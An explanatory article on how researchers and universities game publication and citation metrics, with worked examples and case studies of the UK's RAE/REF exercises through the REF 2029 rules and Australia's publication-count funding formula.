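# Gaming of publication and citation metrics under national research evaluation

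## What research evaluation counts, and what gaming means

Gaming, in research evaluation, means raising a measure of research performance, such as a count of papers or citations, by actions that add little or nothing to the value of the research. The rewards for gaming have grown since the 1980s, when governments began to adopt performance-based research funding, which allocates part of universities' research money according to measured or judged past results. Before that, according to the European Commission, post-war European states had generally given each university a single block grant. The United Kingdom launched the first performance-based system in 1986. Hammarfelt, Nelhans and colleagues (2016), in *The heterogeneous landscape of bibliometric indicators*, credit Australia with the first comprehensive system built on bibliometric measures (counts of publications and citations), and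 cite a tally of 14 countries that had a performance-based system or were planning one by 2010.

The Research on Research Institute's *Next-generation research assessment* (2025) distinguishes four main types of national system: a formula that turns indicators into funding, peer review that decides funding, peer review meant to help institutions improve, and national evaluation of individual researchers. Rushforth, Sivertsen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 countries between 2010 and 2024 in *A new typology of national research assessment systems* and found that several had moved gradually from a narrow idea of excellence towards broader criteria. De Rijcke and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature widely in *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use* and concluded that assessment puts pressure on researchers to meet its criteria, whether those rest on citations or on peer review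 panels.

### How a national rule reaches a researcher

Most national formulas pay universities and do not refer to individual researchers. Sweden allocated 10 per cent of its annual university funding from 2009, and 20 per cent from 2014, using two equally weighted indicators: external grants, and a combined measure of publications and citations. The model's designers advised against using it inside universities. Hammarfelt and colleagues then asked the 27 Swedish institutions that award doctorates how they divided their own money, and 24 of the 26 that replied used bibliometric measures somewhere. Uppsala University said its scheme was meant to improve its results in the government's allocation, and undertook to revise it, as far as possible, whenever the government's model changed.

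Some of these schemes paid for individual papers. An author at Luleå University of Technology received 35,000 Swedish kronor (about €3,800) for a peer-reviewed article, and another 35,000 if a major citation database indexed it or the journal was in the upper tier of Norway's national list. Staff could spend the money on research time, travel and other expenses. Chinese universities also paid cash for papers, on a larger scale.

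Career rules affect individuals more directly. Since 2012, Italian academics have needed a national qualification before they can become associate or full professors. In the sciences, candidates must pass thresholds on two of three measures: journal articles, citations and the h-index (explained below). Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, note that the first thresholds were medians, so a candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on each of two measures before a committee looked at the application.

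Between these extremes, universities have a good deal of local discretion and use it in different ways. Hammarfelt and colleagues found that many of the Swedish schemes seemed to strengthen the national incentives, while others worked against them by using different indicators. Polish law required every faculty to evaluate its academics periodically but left the criteria to the faculty. *Local use of metrics for the research assessment of academics* (Kulczycki, Rozkosz and colleagues, 2020) found that 72.4 per cent of the faculties analysed scored individuals with the points that the state had designed for scoring institutions. Only 28 per cent of Polish faculties supplied usable documents, so the national share could differ. Some of the pressure to use the national rules came from staff. When one dean tried to ignore articles outside the top journals, the staff rebelled and asked for the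 national rules, which they found easier to meet.

The pressure an evaluation system creates is also not proportional to the money it distributes. Aagaard (2015), in *How incentives trickle down*, calls Norway a puzzle because its national indicator moves little money yet shapes local management in many places. Part of the explanation is reputation, which a published score affects whether or not money follows. Another part is management, since *The missing link* (2019), a study of university managers, found that they partly decide how strongly a national system affects their staff.

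### The indicators

Two commercial databases, Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus, determine much of what evaluators can count. The 2026 edition of Clarivate's Journal Citation Reports, which draws on the core of Web of Science, covers 22,643 journals. Yuan Ze University (2026) lists 15,023 in the natural sciences, 7,721 in the social sciences and 3,460 in the arts and humanities, with some journals in more than one group. Scopus covers more than 29,100 active journals and 426,000 books, according to IUB Library's *Scopus* guide. Neither database covers all scholarship. Web of Science covers medicine and the natural sciences well, but its coverage of the humanities and social sciences is rarely good enough for evaluation, and its coverage of work in languages other than English is especially weak.

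A researcher's publication count depends on how co-authored papers are credited. For a researcher with three papers, one written alone, one with a single co-author and one with three co-authors, whole counting gives 3. Fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors, gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. The choice of method also creates an incentive. The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, adopted whole counting expressly to encourage collaboration. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) argues that whole counting distorts comparisons between fields because it gives every co-author full credit for the same paper.

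Citation impact means citations per paper. Citation rates vary widely between fields, so evaluators usually divide the figure by the average for the field. *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) sets out the normalised score, c/c₀, where c is a paper's citations and c₀ is the average for its field. Evaluators normally compare papers of the same year. A paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 8 scores 1.5, as does a paper with 3 citations in a field that averages 2.

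The journal impact factor describes a journal, though evaluators often apply it to the people who publish there. Clarivate's *JCR Reference Guide 2025* defines it as the number of citations a journal receives in one year to items from the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, recalculated the 2016 figure for the biology journal *Cell* by dividing 26,570 citations by 869 items, which gave 30.6, close to the official 30.4. They also show a flaw in the formula, which counts citations to editorials, letters and news in the numerator but includes only articles and reviews in the denominator. Excluding citations to those other items, and citations that the database could not match to a particular paper, would have lowered the factor for *Nature* from 40.1 to 33.2.

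The most popular metric for individuals is the h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. It is the largest number h such that h of an author's papers have at least h citations each. An author whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 4 citations has an h-index of 4. One more citation to each of the last two papers raises the h-index by a quarter, to 5, but total citations by only about 6 per cent, from 31 to 33. Hirsch thought self-citation would distort h less than it distorts total citations, since most self-citations go to papers where they don't affect h. But he added that anyone trying to inflate the index would target the papers that fall just short of the citations needed to raise it.

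A narrow definition of self-citation counts only researchers' citations to their own papers, while a broad one counts any citation in which the citing and cited papers share an author. Suppose Ana and Ben write a paper together and it gains ten citations: two from Ana's later solo papers, three from Ben's and five from strangers. On the narrow definition, Ana's self-citation rate is 20 per cent and Ben's is 30. On the broad one, the rate is 50 per cent for both. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, cite a study of more than half a million citations to Norwegian papers in which the narrow definition gave 11 per cent and the broad one 21. They also checked by hand a researcher whom a published ranking had listed at 92 per cent on the broad definition. The researcher's own share was under 25 per cent, and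 a prolific co-author had supplied much of the rest.

### Five responses to a rewarded count

If a government starts paying for publications and the national count rises by a fifth, several kinds of behaviour could be responsible, and they should have different names.

Researchers may respond by doing more or better research, which is the policy's aim and not gaming. *Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research performance* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 articles on 11 countries and found generally positive results, especially where peer reviewers used metrics. But when a study measures performance by the same count that the state rewards, the other responses can also look like improvement.

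A payment also gives people a reason to report papers they were already writing. Honest reporting of this kind raises the count without changing the research, but it is not gaming either, because it makes the count more accurate. False reporting is gaming. Researchers enter most of the records in Swedish universities' own databases themselves, with little checking, and Hammarfelt and colleagues point out the temptation to record work as peer-reviewed when it was not.

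Moving work to outlets that count is harder to classify as gaming, because such moves are often the stated aim of the evaluation. The architects of the Swedish formula wanted researchers to publish more on the international market, and after Uppsala's arts faculty adopted a local model, its scholars published more in English and more in peer-reviewed outlets. Whether research benefits depends on which readers lose access to it. De Rijcke and colleagues cite a study of 21 disciplines in Australia; in ten of them, the four publication types that the government counted were not the four that researchers thought most important. They also cite British research managers who discouraged writing for professional journals, which practitioners read. Moving to a journal with no genuine peer review only because it counts is gaming by any definition.

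Splitting one piece of work into several papers, or "salami slicing", is gaming when readers learn nothing from the separate papers that they would not have learned better from one. A large project can also produce separate results for different audiences, and an outsider may struggle to tell legitimate splitting from gaming. Critics blamed the British assessment exercise for salami slicing, but a study in 2000 did not support that claim, so the evidence is less settled than the practice's reputation suggests.

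Strategic citing covers self-citation, citation clubs whose members cite one another, and reviewers who press authors to cite them. It is gaming when the cited work contributes nothing to the paper that cites it. Self-citation may also attract citations from others. Abramo and colleagues quote an estimate that each extra self-citation brings about one further citation from other people after a year and about three after five years. A rise in self-citation does not prove gaming, because authors who know that a committee will count citations may become more careful to credit their own relevant earlier work. Citation clubs are even harder to detect, because their members need not have written a paper together. One way around this is to measure inwardness, the share of a country's citations that come from the country itself. Journals also game citations. Clarivate withheld impact factors from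 17 journals in 2024, up from four the year before. Retraction Watch (2025) describes the grounds for the following year's suppressions as an unusually high rate of self-citation or "citation stacking", where journals cite one another at an unusually high rate.

A rising count may therefore have causes unrelated to the policy. Spanish research output grew after an evaluation scheme began in 1989, but critics of the claim that the scheme caused the growth pointed to larger research budgets, more researchers and a maturing scientific system. Settling such a dispute requires a comparison with places or fields that the policy did not affect. Asking participants helps only partly. The Polish deans whom Kulczycki and colleagues interviewed described copying the national criteria as "playing the game" but did not regard it as gaming.

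### One year's research under different rules

An early-career researcher with a year's results to publish could write one strong paper for a prestigious journal, which would receive 30 citations, or three weaker papers for ordinary journals, which would receive 6 citations each. The table uses the journal weights that Norway's system gave to articles, 3 points in the upper tier and 1 in the lower.

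| Rule | One strong paper | Three weaker papers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 3 |
| Journal-weighted count | 3 | 3 |
| Total citations | 30 | 18 |
| h-index, with no earlier papers | 1 | 3 |

The plain count favours splitting by three to one. The weighted count scores the two plans equally if a prestigious journal accepts the strong paper, but such journals reject most of what they receive. If the strong paper has an even chance of acceptance and otherwise goes to an ordinary journal, its expected score is 2 points, against 3 for the safer plan. Total citations favour the strong paper unless the weaker ones average more than ten citations each. The researcher can narrow that gap by self-citation. If the second paper cites the first and the third cites both, the total for the three rises from 18 to 21. The h-index, which Hirsch offered as an improvement on paper counts, also favours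 splitting here. At Luleå's rates, the single paper would have earned 70,000 kronor and the three at least 105,000.

### Goodhart's law and constitutive effects

Goodhart's law, as the blog Trial and Error words it, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The table shows why. When nobody is paid by the paper, a long list of publications is fair evidence of a lot of research, because splitting work into more papers takes effort and brings little benefit. Payment per paper rewards splitting, so an assessor can infer less from a long list. How fast and how far this happens depends on the rule, the sums involved and how easily someone can check.

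Some scholars think this framing misses the larger change. In *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, Dahler-Larsen (2014) objects to the term "unintended consequences" because it assumes that someone had clear intentions and that the indicator had a valid meaning to begin with. The alternative term, "constitutive effects", refers to the ways indicators help define the activity they measure, including what researchers take quality to be. For example, De Rijcke and colleagues describe fieldwork in which Dutch biomedical researchers used the impact factor to choose what to read when there were far too many papers. The researchers also brought up indicators when discussing whom to collaborate with, who should be first author, and how much more laboratory time a project deserved. None of them was cheating, and it is hard to say how they would have judged work without the indicators.

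This narrows the idea of gaming, because calling a practice gaming means judging it by some standard of research value apart from the indicator. Such a standard is easy to supply for invented peer review or pointless citation, but much harder for a cautious choice of topic. Baccini and colleagues list risk avoidance among the main constitutive effects, along with the neglect of tasks that earn no credit. In a worldwide survey of demographers, the neglected tasks included writing referee reports, on which peer review depends.

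## The United Kingdom since 1986 and the choice of what to submit

The United Kingdom has relied on expert readers to assess research since 1986. In principle, these readers can judge research independently of any indicator, yet universities and researchers have still found ways to improve their results without improving the research. The national exercise became known as the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), which last ran in 2008. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced it and ran in 2014 and 2021. Universities are now preparing for REF 2029.

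### How grades become money

*Research Excellence Framework review evidence report* (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018) explains that British universities compete for grants for particular projects and also receive institutional funding that they can spend as they see fit. The national evaluation exercise influences how the institutional funding is distributed. REF 2029 (2026), the team running the current exercise, says around £2 billion a year depends on the results.

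Each university sorts its research by subject into "units of assessment" and submits a selection of outputs from each. Most are journal articles, but books, software and performances also qualify. Panels of academics grade every output from four stars, for world-leading work, down to one star or unclassified. Since 2014 they have also graded case studies of the research's effects outside academia. The funding bodies calculate each university's funding from the grades and the number of researchers. After REF 2014, England's formula weighted four-star work four times as heavily as three-star work and paid nothing for lower grades. League tables often use the average grade instead, which doesn't reflect how many researchers a department left out of its submission.

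Panels' grades can correlate closely with indicators. Kelly and Burrows (2011) found that the quality of the journals in each submission, research income per head and the scale of research activity predicted 83 per cent of the variance in the sociology results of RAE 2008. The panel may not have graded by journal title, since better journals may publish better sociology. But a department could still reasonably use journal rank to predict its grade.

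Digital Science's *Evidence for Excellence* (2014) examined what researchers chose to submit for signs that they were trying to predict what panels would favour. Its hypothesis was that what academics describe as excellent work in their field differs from what they believe will sway a panel reading many submissions. Over successive exercises, submissions shifted towards journal articles and away from conference papers in engineering and books in the social sciences.

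### Publishing before 1992, 1996 and 2001

The organisers of the RAE changed their criteria from one exercise to the next, so it was possible to check whether publishing changed as well. In *UK Research Assessment Exercises* (2008), the bibliometrician Henk Moed examined almost 20 years of data on UK science and found a different pattern in the years before each of three exercises.

For the 1992 exercise, the organisers asked for total publication counts, and UK scientists published substantially more articles. For 1996, the organisers announced a shift from quantity to quality, and UK authors gradually published more in journals with relatively high citation impact. Between 1997 and 2000, ahead of the 2001 exercise, universities raised their number of active researchers. The staff's combined output of papers did not rise correspondingly, so Moed inferred that universities had encouraged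 staff to collaborate more, or at least to co-author more. If five members of a ten-person department write two papers each, and each adds a different one of the other five as a co-author, the department has ten active researchers but still only ten papers.

The order of events fits the changes in the rules well, but Moed infers motives from timing. Scientists in many countries, including some with no RAE, were co-authoring more in the late 1990s, and databases were adding journals. With only three exercises and a different predicted response for each, it is also easy to find an explanation that fits after the fact. Moed also observed a slight upward trend in the citation impact of UK research over the whole period, which is compatible with some real improvement. The first pattern is the hardest to attribute to other causes, because a request for total counts gives a direct reason to publish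 more. The third is the weakest evidence of gaming, because publication records don't show whether an added co-author contributed to the work.

### Leaving people out

Until 2014, universities decided which of their eligible academics to enter. Suppose a department of ten had six people who produced only four-star work, two who produced only three-star work and two who produced only two-star work. Under the English weights, which counted four-star work as four, three-star as one and two-star as zero, the whole department would earn 26 units of funding for its outputs and an average grade of 3.4. If it left out the two weakest people, it would still earn 26 units, and its average would rise to 3.75. If it also left out the next two, its average would reach 4.0 but its funding would fall to 24 units. A university could therefore improve its reputation without losing funding by leaving out people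 with only two-star work, but it had to give up some funding if it also left out those with three-star work to raise its rank further.

The rules for impact case studies gave departments another reason to leave people out. In REF 2014, a department submitting fewer than 15 full-time-equivalent staff needed two case studies, and one submitting 15 to just under 25 needed three. A department of 16 with only two convincing case studies could avoid needing a third by leaving out two people.

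The official totals suggest how often universities left staff out. Universities entered about 52,000 full-time-equivalent staff in 2014. In 2021, when they had to enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, they entered about 76,000, or 46 per cent more. The workforce also grew over that period, so the increase overstates how many people they had been leaving out.

Selection sometimes led to support rather than exclusion. Before REF 2014, one university rehearsed the process by having its researchers submit their four best recent pieces to small panels of colleagues. It offered those who fell short mentoring, an early sabbatical or a break from teaching, which could improve their research.

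### Hiring before the census date

In REF 2014, a university could submit work that a researcher had done elsewhere over the previous five years or more, as long as it employed the researcher on the census date, 31 October 2013. Hiring could therefore raise a department's grade at once without changing the country's research.

Academic pay offers some evidence that universities competed for academics with strong publications. De Fraja, Facchini and Gathergood (2016), in *Academic Salaries and Public Evaluation of University Research*, matched the salaries of UK full professors to their departments' results in REF 2014. Departments with better results had higher average pay and more unequal pay. The researchers attributed this to the rule that let academics take their publications with them when they changed university. Such recruitment can help research if good researchers move to places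 where they work better, but the premium that universities pay for papers that already exist is wasteful.

Fractional appointments made the same strategy cheaper. A contract for one day a week (0.2 of a full-time post) was enough to enter someone in 2014, and that person could supply as many outputs as a full-time colleague. A department of ten full-time staff, each with four three-star outputs, might hire two eminent professors on 0.2 contracts, each with four four-star outputs. Its full-time-equivalent staff would grow by 4 per cent, but a sixth of its outputs would be four-star, and its funding units for outputs would rise from 10 to 15.6. A gain that large makes the strategy plausible, but a fractional contract by itself is weak evidence of gaming, since there are other reasons to hold one. Clinicians, for example, often divide their time between a university and a hospital.

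### Publishing to the deadline

Researchers can also respond to assessment deadlines, and the evidence for this is much stronger. In *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (*Research Policy*, 2023), Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues studied 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers, comparing papers published shortly before the deadlines with papers published after them. Papers published just before a deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors. Both trends reversed abruptly after the deadline.

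An early draft by Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues, *Evaluation short-termism in Science*, covered only publications that universities had submitted for assessment, 190,963 to REF 2014 and 211,694 to RAE 2008. According to Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018), the number of publications rose by 35 per cent ahead of the deadline and citations fell by 12 per cent. If universities preferred to submit recent work, or had recently hired young staff with no older papers, the sample would contain more late publications even if nobody had rushed. The 2023 study removed this problem by including papers that no university had submitted.

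Two further points support the deadline as the cause. Recent papers' shorter time to collect citations would not explain a sudden change after a deadline, because that disadvantage grows smoothly. Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* also reports that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK. This comparison follows the same people, but those who move abroad may also change job, projects and collaborators.

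The harm to research is less certain than the change in timing. If the draft's two figures share a baseline, 35 per cent more papers with 12 per cent fewer citations each would still mean about 19 per cent more citations in total. Publishing a finished paper three months early does no harm. More seriously, the lower impact factors suggest that some authors secured a publication date by settling for an easier journal or stopping work too soon. Groen-Xu argued that long projects suffer most, because a five-yearly assessment matters little in computer science but can disrupt fields with longer projects. In a summary of the draft, Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues proposed varying the length of assessment cycles by field.

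### The Stern review and the 2021 rules

In December 2015 the government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the exercise, and he reported in July 2016. He thought the exercise was basically sound. In *Lord Stern’s review of REF*, published in Times Higher Education, he wrote that UK research had grown stronger in virtually all subjects since 1986, and that most of his recommendations were meant to tackle "important distortions" in the exercise.

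Stern (2016), in *Building on Success and Learning from Experience*, proposed three changes to what universities submit. Universities would enter all research-active staff, so they could no longer choose whom to leave out. Each department would submit an average number of outputs per person, with more from some people and fewer from others, so including a less productive colleague would do less damage. Outputs would stay with the university where the author produced them, so another university could not acquire a finished publication record by hiring its author.

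The funding bodies adopted the first two for REF 2021. Departments submitted 2.5 outputs per full-time post, with between one and five from each person. The funding bodies compromised on the third by allowing both the old and the new employer to submit a paper whose author had moved. They also made universities explain the research connection of most staff on contracts between 0.2 and 0.29 of full time.

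Under these rules, universities did much of their selecting among papers rather than among researchers. They submitted about 3.7 outputs per full-time post in 2014 and about 2.4 in 2021. A researcher with papers worth four, three, three and two stars averages 3.0 if the university submits all four, but 3.5 if it submits only the best two. This helps explain why the share of outputs with four stars rose from 22 to 36 per cent even though universities entered far more people, and it makes the rise poor evidence that British research improved.

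Universities could also use employment contracts to select whose work they submitted. Only staff with significant responsibility for research had to be entered, so a university could move a weaker researcher to a teaching-only contract before the census date. The share of UK academics on such contracts rose in the years before REF 2021, but so did student numbers, and national totals cannot show why a university changed a particular contract. Universities could also submit papers by former staff, including people they had made redundant and no longer had to pay.

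### The rules for REF 2029

The REF team published the final rules on 11 November 2026. Universities must submit by 24 November 2028 and will receive their results in December 2029. Dementia Researcher's *REF 2029 Guidance* (2026) sets out the new weights: 55 per cent for research outputs, 25 for impact and 20 for strategy, people and research environment.

The main change is that universities no longer submit a list of staff at all. The table compares the rules of the three exercises.

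| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who count | Those the university selected, on a census date | All with significant responsibility for research, on a census date | The same group, averaged over 2025–26 and 2026–27 |
| Outputs | Normally four per person | 2.5 per full-time post | 2.5 per full-time post |
| Limits for one person | Four | One to five | No minimum; normally no more than five |
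| Papers from before a move | New employer could submit them | Old and new employers could both submit them | Old employer only, with an exception for long projects |

A university can now submit a paper only if it has a "substantive link" to it. An author who contributed significantly must have worked there for at least 12 continuous months, at 0.2 of full time or more, in a role with an explicit expectation of research. The employment must cover the date of publication or the period when the author did the research, normally the two years before publication. The stated aims of the output rules, first issued in June 2025, include addressing concerns about the "import" of staff with eligible outputs and encouraging universities to hire for future work (REF 2029, 2025).

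The new rules make it much less useful to hire people for their past papers, but they make it easier for a department to rely on the work of a few people. A department with 40 full-time posts must supply 100 outputs in both exercises. In 2021 each of the 40 had to provide at least one, so the 15 most successful could supply at most 75. In 2029, 20 people can supply all 100. The other 20 still count towards the department's size, which affects its funding. If one person supplies more than five, the department must explain why in a statement that panels read but do not score directly. Some would call this gaming, while a defender would answer that the exercise now assesses departments and spares individuals the pressure to produce a paper for every cycle.

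The January 2026 version of the output rules can still be gamed in other ways, though nobody can know how far universities will do so until they submit. A paper is linked to a university if its author was employed there on the day of publication, so a university can still gain by hiring someone whose papers are finished but not yet out. Someone on a 0.2 contract adds only half an output to the number required of a department but can supply five. A university can also submit the same paper to more than one unit if the subject fits, although submitting it to more than two makes an audit more likely.

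The funding bodies deliberately allowed some of this flexibility. They paused the exercise in 2025, and GuildHE's *REF 2029 post pause decisions and next steps* lists portability among the rules they then relaxed. Under the exception for books and other long projects, a new employer can submit work that appeared up to five years before the author arrived. The funding bodies wanted to stop universities from cutting investment in slow research, but the exception also lets universities keep hiring academics for books already published. The rules on redundancy are stricter than before. A university cannot submit a paper that came out after it made the author compulsorily redundant if that job is its only link to the paper. Papers that appeared while the author still worked there remain eligible.

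Citation data will keep a limited role in REF 2029. According to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), the panels for medicine and for the physical sciences will use them in different ways, only one social science sub-panel will use them, and the arts and humanities panel will not use them.

Roberts also reports that the final rules limit AI in the assessment process to internal administration and leave judgements of quality to people. Universities prepare their submissions separately, and a November 2025 study, accompanied by the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*, found that some were already using generative AI to assess research for the REF. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* permits its use for modelling submissions and analysing citation patterns, but reserves decisions on quality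 and selection for people. Such modelling could make it easier to search for the most profitable selection of papers, whoever makes the final decision.

Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* describes a survey of almost 400 academics and professional staff. Two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using AI to support their internal assessment of outputs, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with panels using it to assess them. One argument for AI is that it could reduce the cost of the exercise, which was £471 million for REF 2021.

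Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the funding bodies, promised that the exercise after 2029 would not change radically without testing. Firth said the REF was "not the place to experiment" because so much money depends on it (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026). *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* (Salmon, 2026) reports that many speakers at a conference of university leaders that same week wanted the next exercise to look quite different. Research England's incoming head, Christopher Smith, called planning for it a "critical priority" but warned that it would be a disaster if those plans undermined REF 2029.

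## Australia's payment per publication and the dispute over quality

In the 1990s Australia paid universities through a formula based partly on how many publications their staff produced, without the expert readers on whom the British exercise relies. A paper in a minor journal earned as much as one in *Nature*. Linda Butler, a bibliometrician at the Australian National University, argued in the early 2000s that academics responded by publishing more work with less impact. The case became a standard warning against paying for publications. But in 2017 three researchers reanalysed it and concluded that Australian research had improved.

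### What the formula counted

The Australian government funded university research through project grants, which two research councils awarded after peer review, and through block grants for universities' running costs. It earmarked about 5 per cent of the block funding for research and research training. According to Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, a formula had divided the earmarked money among universities since the beginning of the 1990s. The formula at first used only the income that universities earned from outside sources, but the government later added research students and publications.

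Accounts of the policy date it to either 1993 or 1995 because the change came in stages. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and publications entered the funding formula in 1995. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) dates the link to 1993, which is reasonable because the money universities received in 1996 depended on work published in 1993 and 1994.

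The largest scheme, the Research Quantum, distributed A$218.6 million in 1996. Research income determined 82.5 per cent of the allocation, publications 12.5 per cent and completed research degrees 5 per cent. By 2000 the weight of publications had fallen to 10 per cent. Two smaller schemes, for postgraduate awards, gave publications a weight of about 5 per cent. Butler divided the total money that depended on publications by the number of units universities had reported.

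| Funding year | Money tied to publications | Publication units | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

The number of units fell between 1996 and 2000 because the government had narrowed what it counted. Universities had reported 22 types of publication for 1994. After auditing a sample, the government kept only four: books, book chapters, refereed articles and refereed conference papers. A book came to count as five units and everything else as one. The value of a unit then tripled because, from 2001, the government distributed nearly three times as much money by formula. O'Neill (2002) reports a slightly lower peak of A$1,061 for 1995 to 2000 in *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*.

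Universities were competing for shares of a fixed sum. In 2000, a university with 1,000 units that added another 250 while its rivals' output stayed the same would have gained about A$259,000, all of it from the rivals' shares. If every university had increased its output by a quarter, the value of a unit would have fallen to about A$870 and none would have gained. Each university still had a reason to publish more, because it would lose money if the others increased their output and it did not.

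The sums were small for a university. If the earmarked money was 5 per cent of the block grants, publications determined about half of one per cent of them in 1996. Research income carried several times the weight, so a manager who looked only at the formula would have pressed staff to win grants. But Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money back to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it. Small sums could matter to a researcher, since a thousand dollars may pay for a trip to a conference.

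Some universities also relied on publications for a larger share of their funding than the national weight. In 1999 more than half of the universities received over 10 per cent of their Research Quantum through publications, and one received over 40 per cent. These were mostly the smaller institutions, while the older research universities were at or below 10 per cent. This helps explain why the measure survived criticism. In June 1999 a ministerial discussion paper proposed dropping the publications component, which it said had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The vice-chancellors' committee, which represented all 36 universities receiving the money, argued for keeping it, and the government agreed. The University of Central Queensland later complained that collecting and checking the records cost more than they earned.

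### What Butler found

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler (2003) reported that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, now part of Web of Science, had risen by 25 per cent in a decade. Universities produced more than two-thirds of the country's papers, and Butler had expected their output to fall because of the pressures on them. In an earlier report, summarised in Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, Butler found that the share rose from 2.2 per cent to nearly 2.8 per cent during the 1990s.

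Australia's citations did not keep pace with those of other countries. Butler measured relative citation impact, which is a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. A country with 2.5 per cent of the papers and 2 per cent of the citations scores 0.8. Among 11 OECD countries, Australia fell from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap between it and the ninth-placed country kept widening. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, note that in most of the countries Butler compared, relative impact had improved as the share of papers grew, with Australia the exception.

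Butler then looked at which journals had published the extra papers. In the 2004 chapter, she divided the journals in the Science Citation Index into four equal groups, or quartiles, by average citations per paper. She repeated the division for each five-year period between 1981 and 2000, so a journal could move between quartiles, and calculated Australian universities' share of the papers in each quartile. The table gives the percentage change in that share.

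| Field and period | Top quartile | Second | Third | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sciences, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | −2 | −8 | +22 | −4 |
| All sciences, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | +28 | +15 | +55 | +100 |
| Chemistry, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | +24 | −17 | +124 | +137 |
| Medicine and health, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | +22 | +18 | +84 | +82 |
| Physical sciences, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 | +42 | +63 | +18 | +85 |

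O'Neill reports a similar pattern from a letter that Butler published in *Nature* in October 2002. Between 1995 and 2000, the number of papers doubled in the bottom quartile, rose by half in the third, and rose by about 20 per cent in the top two. The chapter is the better source because it sets out the periods and the method.

Butler found that new universities accounted for less than a third of the increase in publications. In 1988 the government had abolished the separate categories of institutes of technology and colleges of advanced education, and many of these institutions became universities. Staff numbers had also risen, but no faster than before the government started collecting publication data.

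The chapter's best evidence is a comparison with Australian researchers outside the universities, whom the formula did not cover. Butler ran the same analysis for hospitals, government research agencies and CSIRO, the national science organisation, and found no turning point around 1989–93 in any of them. A cause that affected all Australian science, such as a change in how the database handled Australian journals, should have shown up in these sectors too. The comparison is less useful for separating the effects of different university policies, because the reorganisation of 1988 also affected only universities. Butler's check on the new universities does not show how the reorganisation changed the older ones.

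Butler also expected the trend to appear in every field, since the formula applied to all of them, and it largely did. The bottom quartile grew fastest almost everywhere, although in the social sciences it was nearly level with the second. Universities varied much more. Of the 28 that Butler analysed, 24 grew faster after 1989–93 than before, and in 15 of those the bottom quartile grew most. At James Cook University, the top quartile grew most. The University of Adelaide's share of the bottom quartile tripled, while its share of the top one rose by 23 per cent. Butler attributed this variation to the competing signals academics receive from grant panels, promotion committees and their disciplines as well as from the formula. This is plausible, but it also makes the formula's own effect harder to isolate.

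Butler's remaining comparison was with Spain's 1989 scheme, whose role in the growth of Spanish publication output is disputed. The scheme paid salary bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals, so it cannot show what happens when payment doesn't depend on the journal.

Journal quartiles do not show how much of the Australian growth was gaming, because they do not show what the papers contained. An academic who split one study into two papers would have added to the bottom quartile, and so would one who finally wrote up a modest but useful result. The audit rules also made journals in the citation database the easiest place to publish, because the government accepted them all as peer-reviewed but required universities to prove that other journals were. Academics may therefore have moved papers from the many Australian journals that the database left out into minor ones that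 it indexed, which would have enlarged the bottom quartile even if nobody had written more papers or worse ones.

Some people told Butler that the figures were good news because Australia had also increased its presence in the best journals. Butler replied that the government had introduced the formula to reward quality, which a count of publications does not measure. This objection applies whether the research got better or worse.

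### The fall in citations came first

Australia fell from sixth to tenth in the ranking between 1988 and 1993. Universities began reporting publications only in 1993, and publications did not affect funding until 1995. The papers behind the 1993 ranking had already been written, reviewed and printed by then. The formula therefore cannot have caused most of the fall, unless universities had started responding to it years in advance.

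The Bureau of Industry Economics' *Australian Science* (1996), a government study of papers published between 1981 and 1994, confirms the early date of the decline. Citations per Australian paper rose slowly in the early 1980s and levelled off towards the end of the decade, while the world average kept rising. Australia's relative impact therefore fell, and from the late 1980s it fell abruptly. It declined in 15 of the 20 fields, compared with nine for the average country. Immunology, chemistry, materials science and microbiology lost most, while engineering, mathematics and astrophysics gained.

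Denmark, Norway and Sweden had similar falls, although Norway did not link funding to publications until 2005 and Sweden did not until 2009. Australia's relative impact had also dropped in the mid-1970s and later recovered. The Bureau attributed part of the decline to scientifically weaker countries catching up. It also found that countries with more papers per researcher tended to have higher citation rates, and that Australia's papers per researcher had been falling. That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that academics were already flooding the journals before the formula began.

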